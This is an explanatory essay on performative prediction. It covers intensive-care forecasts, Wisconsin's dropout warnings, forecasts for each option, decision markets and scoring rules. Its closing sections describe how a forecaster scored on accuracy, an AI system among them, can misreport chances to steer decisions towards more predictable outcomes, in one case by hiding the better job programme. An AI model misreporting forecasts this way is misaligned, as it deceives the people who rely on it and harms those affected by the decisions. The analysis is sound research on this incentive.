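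As with the water company, no single forecast can be right here, but the ward can make its average forecast match the overall death rate by choosing forecasts at random. Suppose it tells five families in seven, chosen at random, that the risk of death is 69%, and tells the rest that it is 71%. Out of 700 patients, 500 get a forecast of 69% and 450 of them die, while 200 get a forecast of 71% and 40 die. In total 490 die, which is 70%, and the average forecast is also about 70%.

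An auditor who rounded forecasts to the nearest ten points would find this ward perfectly calibrated, yet every family has received a badly misleading number. Patients with a forecast of 69% actually face a 90% risk, and those with a forecast of 71% face a 20% risk.

If the ward forecast 71% for everyone, only 140 of the 700 patients would die. The auditor would find every forecast 51 points too high. Choosing the better-calibrated of these two systems would therefore lead to 350 more deaths.

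Choosing the forecast with the lowest performative risk doesn't solve this if the loss is squared error. That forecast is exactly 70% for everyone, with an error of 0.13, compared with 0.42 for 71%. Its error is low because a forecast of 70% doesn't trigger extra care, so 630 patients die, and their deaths are easy to predict.

The ward could train its model to minimise deaths instead of prediction errors, and then any forecast above 70% would be optimal. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, object to this kind of steering because it treats the people who read the forecast as tools. They imagine modellers who adjust unemployment risk scores so that caseworkers will offer more training places to women. The caseworkers eventually notice, stop trusting the scores and change how they use them, which defeats the modellers' purpose. Doctors would probably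 notice sooner if every chart showed the same 71% forecast.

Zezulka and Genin are equally critical of forecasters who aim only for accuracy. They discuss a model, based on a study from Pittsburgh, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors relied on the model to decide whom to admit, they would send asthmatics home, and more would die than it predicted. If it instead gave them a very high risk, doctors would treat them intensively, and fewer would die than predicted. Only a forecast in between might come true, by leaving doctors unsure enough about treatment that the death rate also fell in between. A forecaster who chose that forecast for its accuracy would leave asthmatics with worse care than the hospital knew how to give.

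### Finding calibrated forecasts without knowing the response

Choosing the random forecasts on the ward required knowing how the doctors would respond. Perdomo's method of randomising doesn't need this knowledge, and it efficiently finds forecasts that pass a wide range of calibration tests. The proof assumes that forecasts affect people's outcomes but not the facts used to make the forecasts, which is reasonable for facts such as a patient's age or a pupil's past grades.

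The method comes from *defensive forecasting*, in which the forecaster corrects past errors instead of trying to foresee anything. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) begins with a simple case. The forecaster predicts 0% in the first round, and from then on predicts 100% if the event happened in the previous round and 0% if it didn't. After T rounds, the average forecast is within 1/T of the average outcome, because every outcome except the last becomes the next forecast.

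On the intensive-care ward, this forecaster would predict certain death after each death and certain survival after each survival. In the long run, about 53% of patients would die and the average forecast would also be 53%, even if the forecaster knew no medicine and never noticed that the forecasts affected mortality.

Calibration requires the outcomes to match the forecasts at each level, which is harder than matching the overall average. For each possible forecast from 0% to 100%, the forecaster adds up the past errors, giving the most weight to those made with similar forecasts for similar people. If the total is positive at 100%, the forecaster predicts 100%, and if it is negative at 0%, the forecaster predicts 0%. Otherwise, the weighted errors cancel out at some forecast in between, which a computer can find by repeatedly halving the range. On the ward, the forecasts would eventually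 hover around 70%.

Perdomo runs this procedure on n people, keeps the forecasting rule from each step, and picks one of those rules at random for each new person. The guaranteed limit on the remaining miscalibration shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many people roughly halve it. For yes-or-no outcomes, forecasts that pass suitable tests are also performatively stable under squared error. This improves on the 2020 theorem because it gives stability without any limit on how sharply people react, though it doesn't make the forecasts optimal.

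Perdomo shows how poor they can be by imagining a public almost as suggestible as the one for whom every forecast came true. The event's probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is above 50%. Again, no single forecast is right. But a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50% and slightly above 50% is right on average, and passes every test that treats nearly identical forecasts nearly alike.

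The forecaster's average squared error is about 0.25, which is as large as the variance of the outcomes and the highest average that any single forecast could have produced. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have had an error of only 0.01.

The restriction to tests that treat similar forecasts alike matters a great deal in the ward, because forecasts just below and just above 70% lead to completely different treatment. A hospital could expose the problem by checking calibration separately on each side of any threshold that triggers treatment. This check would help much less in Perdomo's example, where each forecast is only about one point off.

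*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) similarly shows that a medical prediction model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions. If 30% of patients with a score of 30% died before doctors used the model, and 30% still die afterwards, using it has not changed mortality in that group. The paper also describes models that harm patients but remain good at identifying who will do badly, because the harm makes their predictions come true.

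The reverse also happens, as with the towns that built flood walls. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a review article, warns that successful treatment can look like model error. A hospital that retrained its model on records of successfully treated patients might conclude that such patients had never been in much danger. Calibration after deployment therefore can't show whether a forecast is useful.

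### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023 the US state of Wisconsin ran a system that predicted which pupils would fail to finish high school on time. It used more than 40 factors, including test scores, family income and school size, to label each pupil's risk low, moderate or high. School counsellors mainly used the predictions for pupils about to enter high school. The warnings were meant to be self-defeating, by prompting schools to help pupils at risk.

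Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied about 215,000 pupils who had received predictions in eighth grade, the last year before high school. Nearly 97% of pupils labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk. Given one pupil who graduated on time and one who didn't, the system rated the on-time graduate as lower-risk about 80% of the time.

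The predicted probabilities consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating. White pupils who had an 80% chance of graduating received a score of about 35%, while other pupils with the same chance received about 60%. The effects the study found are too small for successful help from schools to explain these gaps. Perdomo and colleagues call the miscalibration benign because schools mostly need to rank pupils by risk. That is reasonable for the pupils as a whole, but a school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have reached White pupils before other pupils at equal risk.

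The researchers tested whether the warnings helped by comparing pupils just on either side of the cutoffs between labels, a method called *regression discontinuity design*. Pupils got the high-risk label if their predicted chance of graduating was below roughly 75.5%. Pupils just above and below that cutoff were almost the same, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates would probably be due to the label. The researchers included only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

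Among 1,888 pupils near that cutoff, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. Among 2,746 pupils near the cutoff between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. Both results are compatible with no effect and with a large one, since five points is about the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The method also can't measure the system's effect on pupils far from the cutoffs, such as those with a predicted chance of 30%.

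Two earlier randomised trials suggest that any benefit was small. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran a trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, giving roughly half of the schools an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but the researchers found no effect on the other outcomes they measured, such as suspensions and low grades. A two-year trial with 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to establish how the systems affect graduation rates.

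One likely reason for the weak results is that the predictions didn't include guidance on how to help pupils. Wisconsin advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state never prescribed what to do for them or systematically recorded what schools did. Counsellors may also have learned little from the label if they already knew a pupil was struggling.

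Perdomo and colleagues suspect that the individual scores were unnecessary. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and within a school, facts about individual pupils added little to the prediction. They argue that directing help by school and district would have raised graduation rates at least as much. Their argument assumes that help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. If tutoring helps some of those pupils much more than others, a school would gain from predicting who would benefit most, but the Wisconsin scores predicted only who was at risk.

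### How much of the theory has been tested

The Wisconsin study examined a system in real use, but it measured the effect of a label at two cutoffs, not the whole distribution map. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has measured a distribution map from real deployments. To measure one, an institution would have to deploy many different models and record how people responded to each, which would be expensive and sometimes unethical. Even then, it would know the map only for the models it had tried.

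Researchers therefore usually simulate how people respond to a model. In the 2020 paper's test, the loan applicants came from a real credit dataset, but the researchers made up the formula for how applicants would change their finances to get a better score. They also assumed that these changes did not affect whether anyone defaulted. Such simulations can test whether an algorithm converges as the theorem predicts, but not whether real borrowers follow the formula.

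Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, reviewed 84 works on performative prediction and concluded that practitioners still lacked a straightforward way to judge how strongly a particular model affects the outcomes it predicts. They propose a grid that compares the strength of a model's influence with the harm it could do. This seems a sensible way to decide which systems to examine first, but an institution still has to estimate how strong the influence is.

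Retraining is also slow when outcomes take years to appear. Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that methods needing many samples, such as repeated retraining, seem practical only when a simulation can supply them easily. Wisconsin trained a new model every year, but its eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used data on pupils who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16, because later groups had not had time to graduate. At that pace, ten rounds of using a model, waiting for its results and retraining would take about fifty years. Schools would change a great deal in that time for reasons unrelated to the model, but the theorem assumes that the same model always produces the same data.

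## A separate forecast for each option

The intensive-care ward had no single correct forecast to publish, because doctors used the forecast to decide who got extra care. It could have published one forecast that 90% of patients die without extra care and another that 20% die with it. Both would have stayed true whatever the doctors did next. Similarly, the water company could have announced an 80% chance of a shortage without a hose ban and a 10% chance with one. Forecasting the result of each option is the usual remedy for performative forecasts. It works well in both examples, but less well when people confuse these forecasts with others that look very similar.

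### Three forecasts that are easy to confuse

Suppose a country has equal numbers of rich and poor districts, with employment at 70% in the rich ones and 30% in the poor ones. A jobs programme adds 10 points wherever it runs. The government has tried it in all the poor districts and none of the rich ones, so employment is now 40% where the programme runs and 70% where it doesn't.

The minister must now decide whether to run it nationally. Running it everywhere would bring employment to 80% in rich districts and 40% in poor ones, or 60% on average. Ending it everywhere would leave employment at 50%.

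Suppose the minister also has a confidential report on next year's economy. Outsiders think the economy is equally likely to boom, which would add 10 points, or slump, which would remove 10. The minister knows which is coming and will run the programme only in a slump. An outsider who hears that she chose the programme should infer a slump and forecast 50%. If she rejects it, the outsider should infer a boom and forecast 60%.

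| Question | With the programme | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened under past decisions? | 40% | 70% |
| What would happen if somebody imposed the option? | 60% | 50% |
| What will happen, given that the minister chooses it? | 50% | 60% |

Every number in the table is correct for what it measures, but only the middle row shows that the programme helps. An adviser who relied on the bottom row would tell the minister to drop the programme in a slump, even though it would raise employment from 40% to 50%.

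Statisticians write the top row as E[Y | a], the average outcome Y among cases that had option a. They write the middle row as E[Y | do(a)], where "do" means somebody sets the option from outside. The outcomes that one person or district would have under each option are called *potential outcomes*, written Y¹ with the programme and Y⁰ without it.

The top row comes directly from past data, but the middle row requires further assumptions. Poor districts went from 30% to 40%, and that increase measures the programme's effect there if nothing else changed at the same time. The 80% for rich districts is a guess, because nobody has tried the programme in a rich district.

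### Models that harm patients and still look accurate

Medical prediction models usually answer the question in the top row, but hospitals often use them as if they answered the one in the middle row. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, who have the worse outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds the treatment from the patients who benefited most.

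An example with invented numbers shows why the usual check misses this. Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients with slow tumours survive six months, whether or not they are treated. Of every 100 with fast tumours, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it. Among 200 patients, 100 with each type, the new policy therefore leads to 20 more deaths within six months. A common measure of a model's *discrimination* is how often it gives a patient who survived a higher chance of survival than one who died, with ties counted as half. This score rises from 0.60 to 0.71 after the centre adopts the model, because the two groups' survival rates have moved further apart.

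A calibration check would reveal the problem at first, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 20% survived. If the centre then retrained it, the model would predict 20% and pass every later check.

A rising score isn't always a bad sign either. The score would also rise if the centre had previously treated nobody and used the model to start treating patients with slow tumours who did benefit. The score can fall when the model helps, if doctors treat high-risk patients so well that their outcomes become hard to tell from everyone else's. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove which combinations mean harm for a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital used to treat everyone or no one. In their simulations, some harmful models' scores rose by more than 0.1, even without unusually strong treatment effects. Neither accuracy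 score measures whether the model helps, so they recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and compares how their patients fare with the patients of caregivers who don't have it.

### Forecasting potential outcomes

Zezulka and Genin argue that most of the trouble blamed on performativity comes from forecasting the wrong thing. If D is 1 for patients who get a treatment and 0 for those who don't, an ordinary model forecasts

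Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D)

which mixes the two potential outcomes according to whatever doctors did in the past. The pneumonia model's forecast for asthmatics, for example, was close to Y¹, because nearly all of them had received intensive care. A doctor deciding whom to send home needs a forecast of Y⁰, which would have been high for asthmatics.

The mixture also makes a risk score hard to act on. "High risk" may mean that a person will do badly unless somebody intervenes, or whatever anyone does. *Prediction, Projection and Performativity*, by Genin and Zezulka, describes how public employment services have used similar scores in nearly opposite ways. Belgium gave priority to jobseekers at high risk of long-term unemployment. Austria's scheme directed support to a middle group and offered little to those with the best and worst prospects.

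Defenders of the Austrian approach appeal to efficiency and its critics to fairness. Separate forecasts can show whether the two goals conflict. Using Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin estimated how each unemployed person would fare with and without training. Training helped high-risk people more, so giving them the available places narrowed the gap between women's and men's prospects without raising long-term unemployment overall. At least in those data, people who cared about efficiency and people who cared about fairness could have supported the same policy. This conclusion assumes that the records contain everything that affected both who got training and who found work. It also won't hold everywhere, since Zezulka and Genin cite evidence from randomised trials that the people at highest risk often don't benefit most.

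The argument does solve the problem on the ward, because telling doctors both death rates changes which treatment they choose but not the effect of either treatment on patients. A forecaster can therefore be honest and accurate without predicting the doctors' reaction or trying to steer it.

### One predictor for many goals

In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) give a method for learning a separate forecast for each option. They assume that each person has features x and receives a decision or prediction ŷ, and that a yes-or-no outcome is then yes with probability p\*(x, ŷ). They call this *outcome performativity*, because the decision can change the outcome but not the features.

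In their main example, adapted here to jobseekers, half the people suit a classroom course and half suit a work placement. People have a 90% chance of finding a job after the right programme and a 10% chance after the wrong one. An agency assigns the programmes at random and fits a standard statistical model with one term for the type of person and one for the programme. Half the people of each type find work, as do half the people on each programme, so the model forecasts a 50% chance for everybody, which doesn't help the agency choose between programmes. Adding a term for the match between person and programme would fix this example, but in general the agency won't know which terms it needs.

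Kim and Perdomo's algorithm doesn't require the agency to know its goal in advance. The agency lists the goals it might have, each written as a loss, and a set of decision rules for comparison. The algorithm then looks for a rule and a goal for which the predictor's expected loss differs from the loss in the randomised data. When it finds one, it corrects the predictor and searches again. The maximum number of corrections grows as the agency demands smaller errors.

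Once no large mismatch remains, the agency can pick any goal on the list and use the decisions that the predictor rates best for it. The real loss from those decisions is close to their predicted loss, which is no higher than the predicted loss of any comparison rule. Each comparison rule's predicted loss is also close to its real loss, so the agency's choice is nearly as good as the best rule in the comparison set. Even if one goal rewards accurate forecasts and a conflicting one rewards getting people into work, the same predictor can be used for both without retraining. On the ward, by contrast, a model trained for squared error was useless to anyone who wanted fewer deaths.

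The method needs data from randomly assigned decisions, and the theory leaves out some common reactions. It treats people's features as fixed, so it doesn't cover loan applicants who change their finances to get a better score. It also leaves out crowding, because it treats each person's outcome as depending only on their own features and the decision made about them. If the agency sent everyone who suited a placement to the same few employers, the 90% figure would no longer hold.

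### When people respond to the forecast itself

The best reply to Zezulka and Genin starts with their explicit assumption that announcing the forecasts doesn't change the potential outcomes. They describe two ways this assumption might fail. Doctors who hear that a patient will do well in hospital may become complacent and give worse care, or a patient who overhears a bad forecast may respond less well to treatment. They consider both unlikely if the people who choose the treatment don't deliver it, and if the forecasts are kept private or shared tactfully with patients.

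Those conditions are doubtful in a small hospital, where one doctor may do both jobs, and they seldom hold for public policy. Governments publish their forecasts, and the readers include the people whose behaviour is being forecast. Separate forecasts for each option account for a forecast's effect on which option the government picks, but people can still respond to the forecast for the chosen option.

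Suppose a government is considering a subsidy for heat pumps. If it publishes a forecast that a share p of households will install one, installers train more staff and neighbours follow suit. The response function now depends on the option a as well as the forecast, so a correct forecast for each option must satisfy

p = R(a, p)

Suppose that with the subsidy, R = 0.2 + 0.5p. The forecast is correct when R = p, which happens at 40%. If R = 0.1 + 0.5p without the subsidy, the correct forecast is 20%.

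The subsidy therefore adds 10 points if the published forecast stays the same, but 20 points if the government publishes the correct forecast for whichever option it chooses. A pilot in one town without a published forecast would not measure the 20-point effect. If households read the forecasts for both options, their response to the chosen option may also depend on the forecast for the rejected one, so the forecaster would have to calculate the two forecasts together.

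An option can also have several correct forecasts, as in the bank example, or none. If forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run would each be correct if published under one policy, and only a forecast of 30% would be correct under another, nobody can tell which policy makes a run less likely without knowing which forecast the government would publish under the first.

All this requires estimating how the forecast itself affects people. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when that effect can be estimated from past records. If a lender's model always gives the same score to the same kind of applicant, the lender generally can't tell from its records how much of the outcome is due to the score and how much to the kind of applicant. It can if the scores included some randomness or, under certain conditions, if the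 model sorted people into a few categories, as Wisconsin's risk labels did. In either case, the lender must have kept the scores, but ordinary datasets often record only people's features and outcomes.

An institution could also run an experiment. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes randomly assigning people a yes or no prediction and comparing the two groups' outcomes. By its formula, detecting a difference between outcome rates of 40% and 60% takes about 50 people per group, 50% against 55% takes about 770, and 50% against 51% takes about 19,000. Experiments of these sizes would still miss the effect about half the time, because a typical result would only just reach statistical significance. An 80% chance of finding the effect takes roughly twice as many people.

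The simple version of the test also assumes that predictions affect everyone in the same way. If a prediction encouraged half the people and discouraged the other half by the same amount, the two averages would match and the test would show no effect, just as the average jobseeker did equally well on either programme. A national forecast is even harder to test because a government can't easily show a different one to each half of the country.

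### What the choice reveals

The problem shown in the bottom row of the employment table is most serious in *decision markets*, where people bet on what will follow from each option. The economist Robin Hanson described these markets in 1999 and later proposed *futarchy*, a form of government in which voters define success and betting markets are used to judge which policies would achieve it.

Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, uses the example of Tesla's board deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. In one market, traders bet on what the company's share price will be in six months if the board fires him, and they get their money back if he stays. In a second market, they bet on the price if he stays, and they get their money back if he is fired. The board compares the two prices. But if the board's chair fired Musk, traders might conclude that she had come to hate him and would harm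 Tesla in other ways to hurt him. The price conditional on firing could then be low even if a new chief executive would do a better job.

The problem remains when the market makes the decision, as Dynomight shows with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (a 59% chance) or always lands tails (a 41% chance). The organisers will flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B, because the trader wins if others discover that B always lands heads and gets a refund if they discover that it always lands tails and its price falls. Dynomight also proves that if a market cancels bets on low-priced options, no payout rule can always make traders bid what they believe.

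Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, and traders had bid coin B well above coin A by the time he revealed B's nature, 24 hours before the close. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are badly biased, but argues that the bias arises only when information can arrive after traders set the price and before anyone decides. Organisers can avoid that by opening a market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests letting insiders trade, so that prices include what they know, and randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals that would have passed. He gives an example in which selection leads a board to keep a chief executive it should dismiss, but considers such cases rare. Slides for his talk *Conditional Markets* had listed the problem in 2002.

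*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a later reply, argues that markets can create the bias without any insiders. Suppose a city proposes a giant bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. Traders know it is a waste of money, but they also expect markets to approve such monuments more often when the economy is strong. Good and bad times are equally likely, welfare is 50 points higher in good times, and the statue lowers welfare by 5 points. If markets approve it in 60% of good times and 40% of bad ones, then good times are 20 percentage points more likely if the statue is approved than if it is rejected. For someone holding a contract, that difference is worth 10 points of welfare, twice what the statue takes away, so the market approves it.

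Deciding 5% of cases by coin toss would reduce the 10 points only to 9.5. The city would have to toss a coin in more than half of cases before the market rejected the statue. It could instead pay traders only in the cases that a coin decided, which would remove the link with good times. But if a coin decided only 1% of cases, and officials usually followed the market in the rest, a rich contractor could push up the price of its own bid and almost never have to pay for doing so.

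The reply offers little evidence from real markets. Its main example is Ford, whose employees bet on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them. Features whose bets traded at low prices turned out even less popular than those prices implied, perhaps because traders assumed that Ford would test only promising features. But Ford may have cancelled some of the low-priced bets, which would explain the prices equally well.

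Hanson seems to be right about the winning option. Just before the decision, traders who hold contracts on it know that they will be paid according to its results, so they have good reason to price it correctly. But his critics seem to be right that the losing option can be mispriced, because its contracts are about to be refunded and nobody makes money by correcting their price. The price of "no statue" can therefore stay too low until the city orders the statue.

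### Forecasts that nobody tests

The same thing happens without a market, because a government never sees the results of the options it rejected. If a forecast is too optimistic, the government tends to choose that option and then discovers the mistake from the result. It tends to reject an option whose forecast is too pessimistic, so that mistake can last for years. Because forecasts for rejected options go untested, a forecaster can also misreport an option's expected result to sway the choice.

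*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that decides not to offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose chance of survival is below 10% according to a model. That group includes patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO later improves enough to save many of them, the hospital will not find out, because none of them receives it.

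Some of these patients would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts these cases as self-fulfilling too, because the forecast changed how the patient died even though it didn't change the outcome. A doctor can't use the records to tell these deaths from the ones that treatment would have prevented, so the doctor can't learn whether the forecast was any good.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. That would help, but doctors who ignore a poor forecast have often seen something hopeful in the patient, so these patients may do better than others with the same forecast would have. Doctors could avoid this bias by choosing at random some of the patients they treat despite a poor forecast. A hospital might justify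 this when doctors don't know whether the treatment works, but a government can't run such a test on a national budget because it can adopt only one.

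## Why a forecaster scored on accuracy may steer the decision

Governments and companies try to reward forecasters for being right. A city may renew its contract with the consultancy with the best forecasting record, and an AI developer may train a system to score as well as it can on forecasting questions. A forecaster predicting rain can score better only by knowing more about the weather. But when people act on a forecast, the forecaster can also score better by steering the outcome towards something easier to predict, as the video platform could. This can work even under scoring rules designed to give honest forecasts the best expected score.

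### Scores that reward honest forecasts

Some scoring methods encourage exaggeration even when the forecast can't affect the outcome, as with rain. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain, and the penalty is the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. The expected penalty is 0.42 for saying 70%, but only 0.30 for saying 100%.

Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, provided that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The quadratic rule is strictly proper. Its penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance therefore expects a penalty of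 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%.

The logarithmic rule gives the forecaster the logarithm of the probability assigned to whatever happened. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores −0.36 if it rains and −1.20 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong scores negative infinity, so this rule penalizes false certainty much more harshly. Developers use the same rule to train language models to predict text, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out.

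If p is the forecast and q the true chance, the average quadratic penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero for an honest forecast. The second measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest, at 0.25, when the true chance is 50%, and falls to zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. A weather forecaster can't change the second term. But if the forecast changes q, a forecaster may be able to reduce the second term by more than misreporting adds to the first.

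### Pushing the outcome towards certainty

Suppose a city has built a tram line and asks a consultancy for the chance that it will meet its passenger target. Shops near the stops invest more when the forecast is high, which brings more passengers. The true chance is

q = c + k(p − c)

where c is the fixed point, the one forecast that would come true, and k is the strength of the reaction. Let c be 80% and k be 0.3, so that each ten points added to the forecast add three points to the true chance.

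| Forecast | True chance | Cost of misreporting | Cost of unpredictability | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.005 | 0.141 | 0.146 |
| 100% | 86% | 0.020 | 0.120 | 0.140 |

The consultancy gets its highest expected score by announcing that the line is certain to succeed, even though the line would then have a 14% chance of failing. Its expected score is −0.14 instead of −0.16, where higher is better.

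The city might not mind an exaggeration that attracts passengers, but the scoring rule rewards talking down a struggling line just as much. If the fixed point were 20%, the consultancy would score best by saying that the line had no chance, which would cut its true chance to 14%.

A little calculus gives the general result. The penalty simplifies to p² − 2pq + q. When p rises slightly, q rises k times as much, so the penalty changes at the rate 2(p − q) − k(2p − 1). If the best forecast lies between 0% and 100%, that rate must be zero there, which gives

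p − q = k(p − 1/2)

The left side is the exaggeration, which grows with the forecaster's influence and with the distance of the forecast from 50%. When k is 0.3, the best forecast for a tram line with a fixed point of 60% is 67.5%, which raises the true chance to 62.25%. At the same k, the best forecast is 100% for any fixed point above about 79%. If k is more than one half, the consultancy always scores best by forecasting either certain success or certain failure.

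When forecasts are self-defeating, k is negative and the forecaster understates the chance instead of exaggerating it. Suppose the correct forecast is an 80% chance that a hospital runs out of beds this winter, and each ten points added to the forecast lower that chance by three points because more people get vaccinated. The forecaster scores best by forecasting about 74%, which leads fewer people to get vaccinated and raises the chance of a shortage to 82%. The outcome becomes more certain even though the forecast is less certain. This should worry a health ministry more than the tram line case does, because the forecaster scores better by giving a weaker warning.

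In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found the same reversal in a model where forecasts close to certainty pull the true chance back towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks assured. Chan also considered fining forecasters for misreports exposed by an audit that is more likely to catch large misreports than small ones. No fine, however large, makes honesty the best policy under a strictly proper scoring rule, unless the fixed point is 0%, 50% or 100%. As a misreport gets smaller, the expected fine shrinks faster than the gain, so a small enough misreport still benefits the forecaster. Larger fines do bring the forecaster's best report closer to the honest one, which may be enough for a human consultancy, but Chan notes that it is unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm.

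### Why a better scoring rule is hard to find

Switching from the quadratic to the logarithmic scoring rule reduces the error somewhat. The consultancy's best-scoring forecast for the first tram line falls from 100% to about 89%, and the true chance becomes 83%. With a reaction of strength k, the best-scoring forecast can differ from the true chance by up to k/2 under the quadratic rule, but only by up to about 0.22k under the logarithmic rule. When k is 0.3, these limits are 15 and about 7 percentage points.

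Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule removes the incentive to steer the outcome. An honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against the true chance, is always bowl-shaped. Unless the fixed point lies at the bottom of the bowl, the forecaster can gain by moving the true chance away from the bottom. The penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the error, while the gain from moving the outcome grows in proportion to the error, so a small enough misreport raises the expected score.

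Exceptions occur only by coincidence, when the fixed point is exactly where an accurate forecast has the lowest expected score, which is 50% under the quadratic rule, or when the response function is exactly flat at the fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for a smooth response function drawn at random from a broad class, there is zero probability that the best report is both correct and short of complete certainty.

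A forecast that is never exactly right may still be close enough to use, so the researchers also simulated how large the errors would be. They generated 1,000 random linear response functions for questions with five possible outcomes and searched, for each one, for the report with the best quadratic score. The search finished within the time limit for 948 of them. The average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the result of shifting seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The distance was below 0.042 in a quarter of cases and above 0.138 in another quarter.

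Errors of seven points would matter to a finance ministry, but the simulation used randomly generated response functions, not measurements of how any public reacts. It also assumed a forecaster who knows the response function perfectly and cares only about the score. Real forecasters usually know much less about the function, and many would be embarrassed to publish something they didn't believe.

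For questions with two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the exaggeration as small as anyone likes. Under the general formula, the exaggeration is k times the slope of the bowl divided by its curvature. If the bowl follows an exponential curve, this ratio is the same everywhere, and a steeper curve makes it smaller. But the penalty for a small mistake then varies enormously with the probability. With k at 0.3, an exponential curve that limits the exaggeration to one percentage point penalizes a small mistake at 67% about 150 times as heavily as the same mistake at 50%. At 90%, the penalty is about 160,000 times as heavy as at 50%.

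Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that achieves this kind of accuracy has stakes that vary exponentially, so a city would have to pay a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy at some probabilities and a few cents at others. An AI system trained on such a rule might learn very little about the questions where mistakes barely affect its score. The rule also favours one end of the scale when several forecasts would come true. A newspaper scored this way would do best by reporting close to either the highest or the lowest correct chance of a bank run, depending on which end the designer's rule favoured.

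Even this impractical repair fails when a forecast has three or more possible outcomes. Many policy forecasts do, such as whether unemployment will rise, fall or stay the same. For any proper scoring rule, there are response functions under which the best report is wrong by at least some minimum amount. When the forecaster's influence is small, that minimum is roughly proportional to that influence.

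### Hiding the better option

Forecasting each option separately doesn't remove the incentive to steer, because the forecasts still influence which option the government picks, and the government can score only the forecast for that option.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells an example that the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave in 2010. Adapted to policy, the example has a ministry choosing between two job programmes, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance. The ministry will adopt whichever programme has the higher forecast, and it pays the forecaster by the logarithmic scoring rule.

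If the forecaster is honest, the ministry adopts the first programme and the forecaster expects a score of −0.69. Suppose the forecaster instead gives the first programme a 20% chance and reports the second honestly. The ministry then adopts the second programme, and its chance of success falls from 50% to 25%. The forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56, because an event with a 25% chance is easier to predict than a coin toss. Only the forecast for the second programme is tested, and it is correct, so an auditor who reviewed a hundred such decisions would find the forecaster perfectly calibrated.

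The forecaster would gain even more from a third programme that was almost certain to fail. If that programme had a 2% chance of success, the forecaster's expected score on it would be about −0.10, so the forecaster would do best by putting the other two programmes' chances of success below 2%. If the best programme were also the most predictable, for example with a 90% chance of success against 50%, the forecaster would have no reason to lie. The incentive therefore works mainly against promising options with uncertain results. Those are probably new policies, since a ministry usually knows more about how its existing ones perform.

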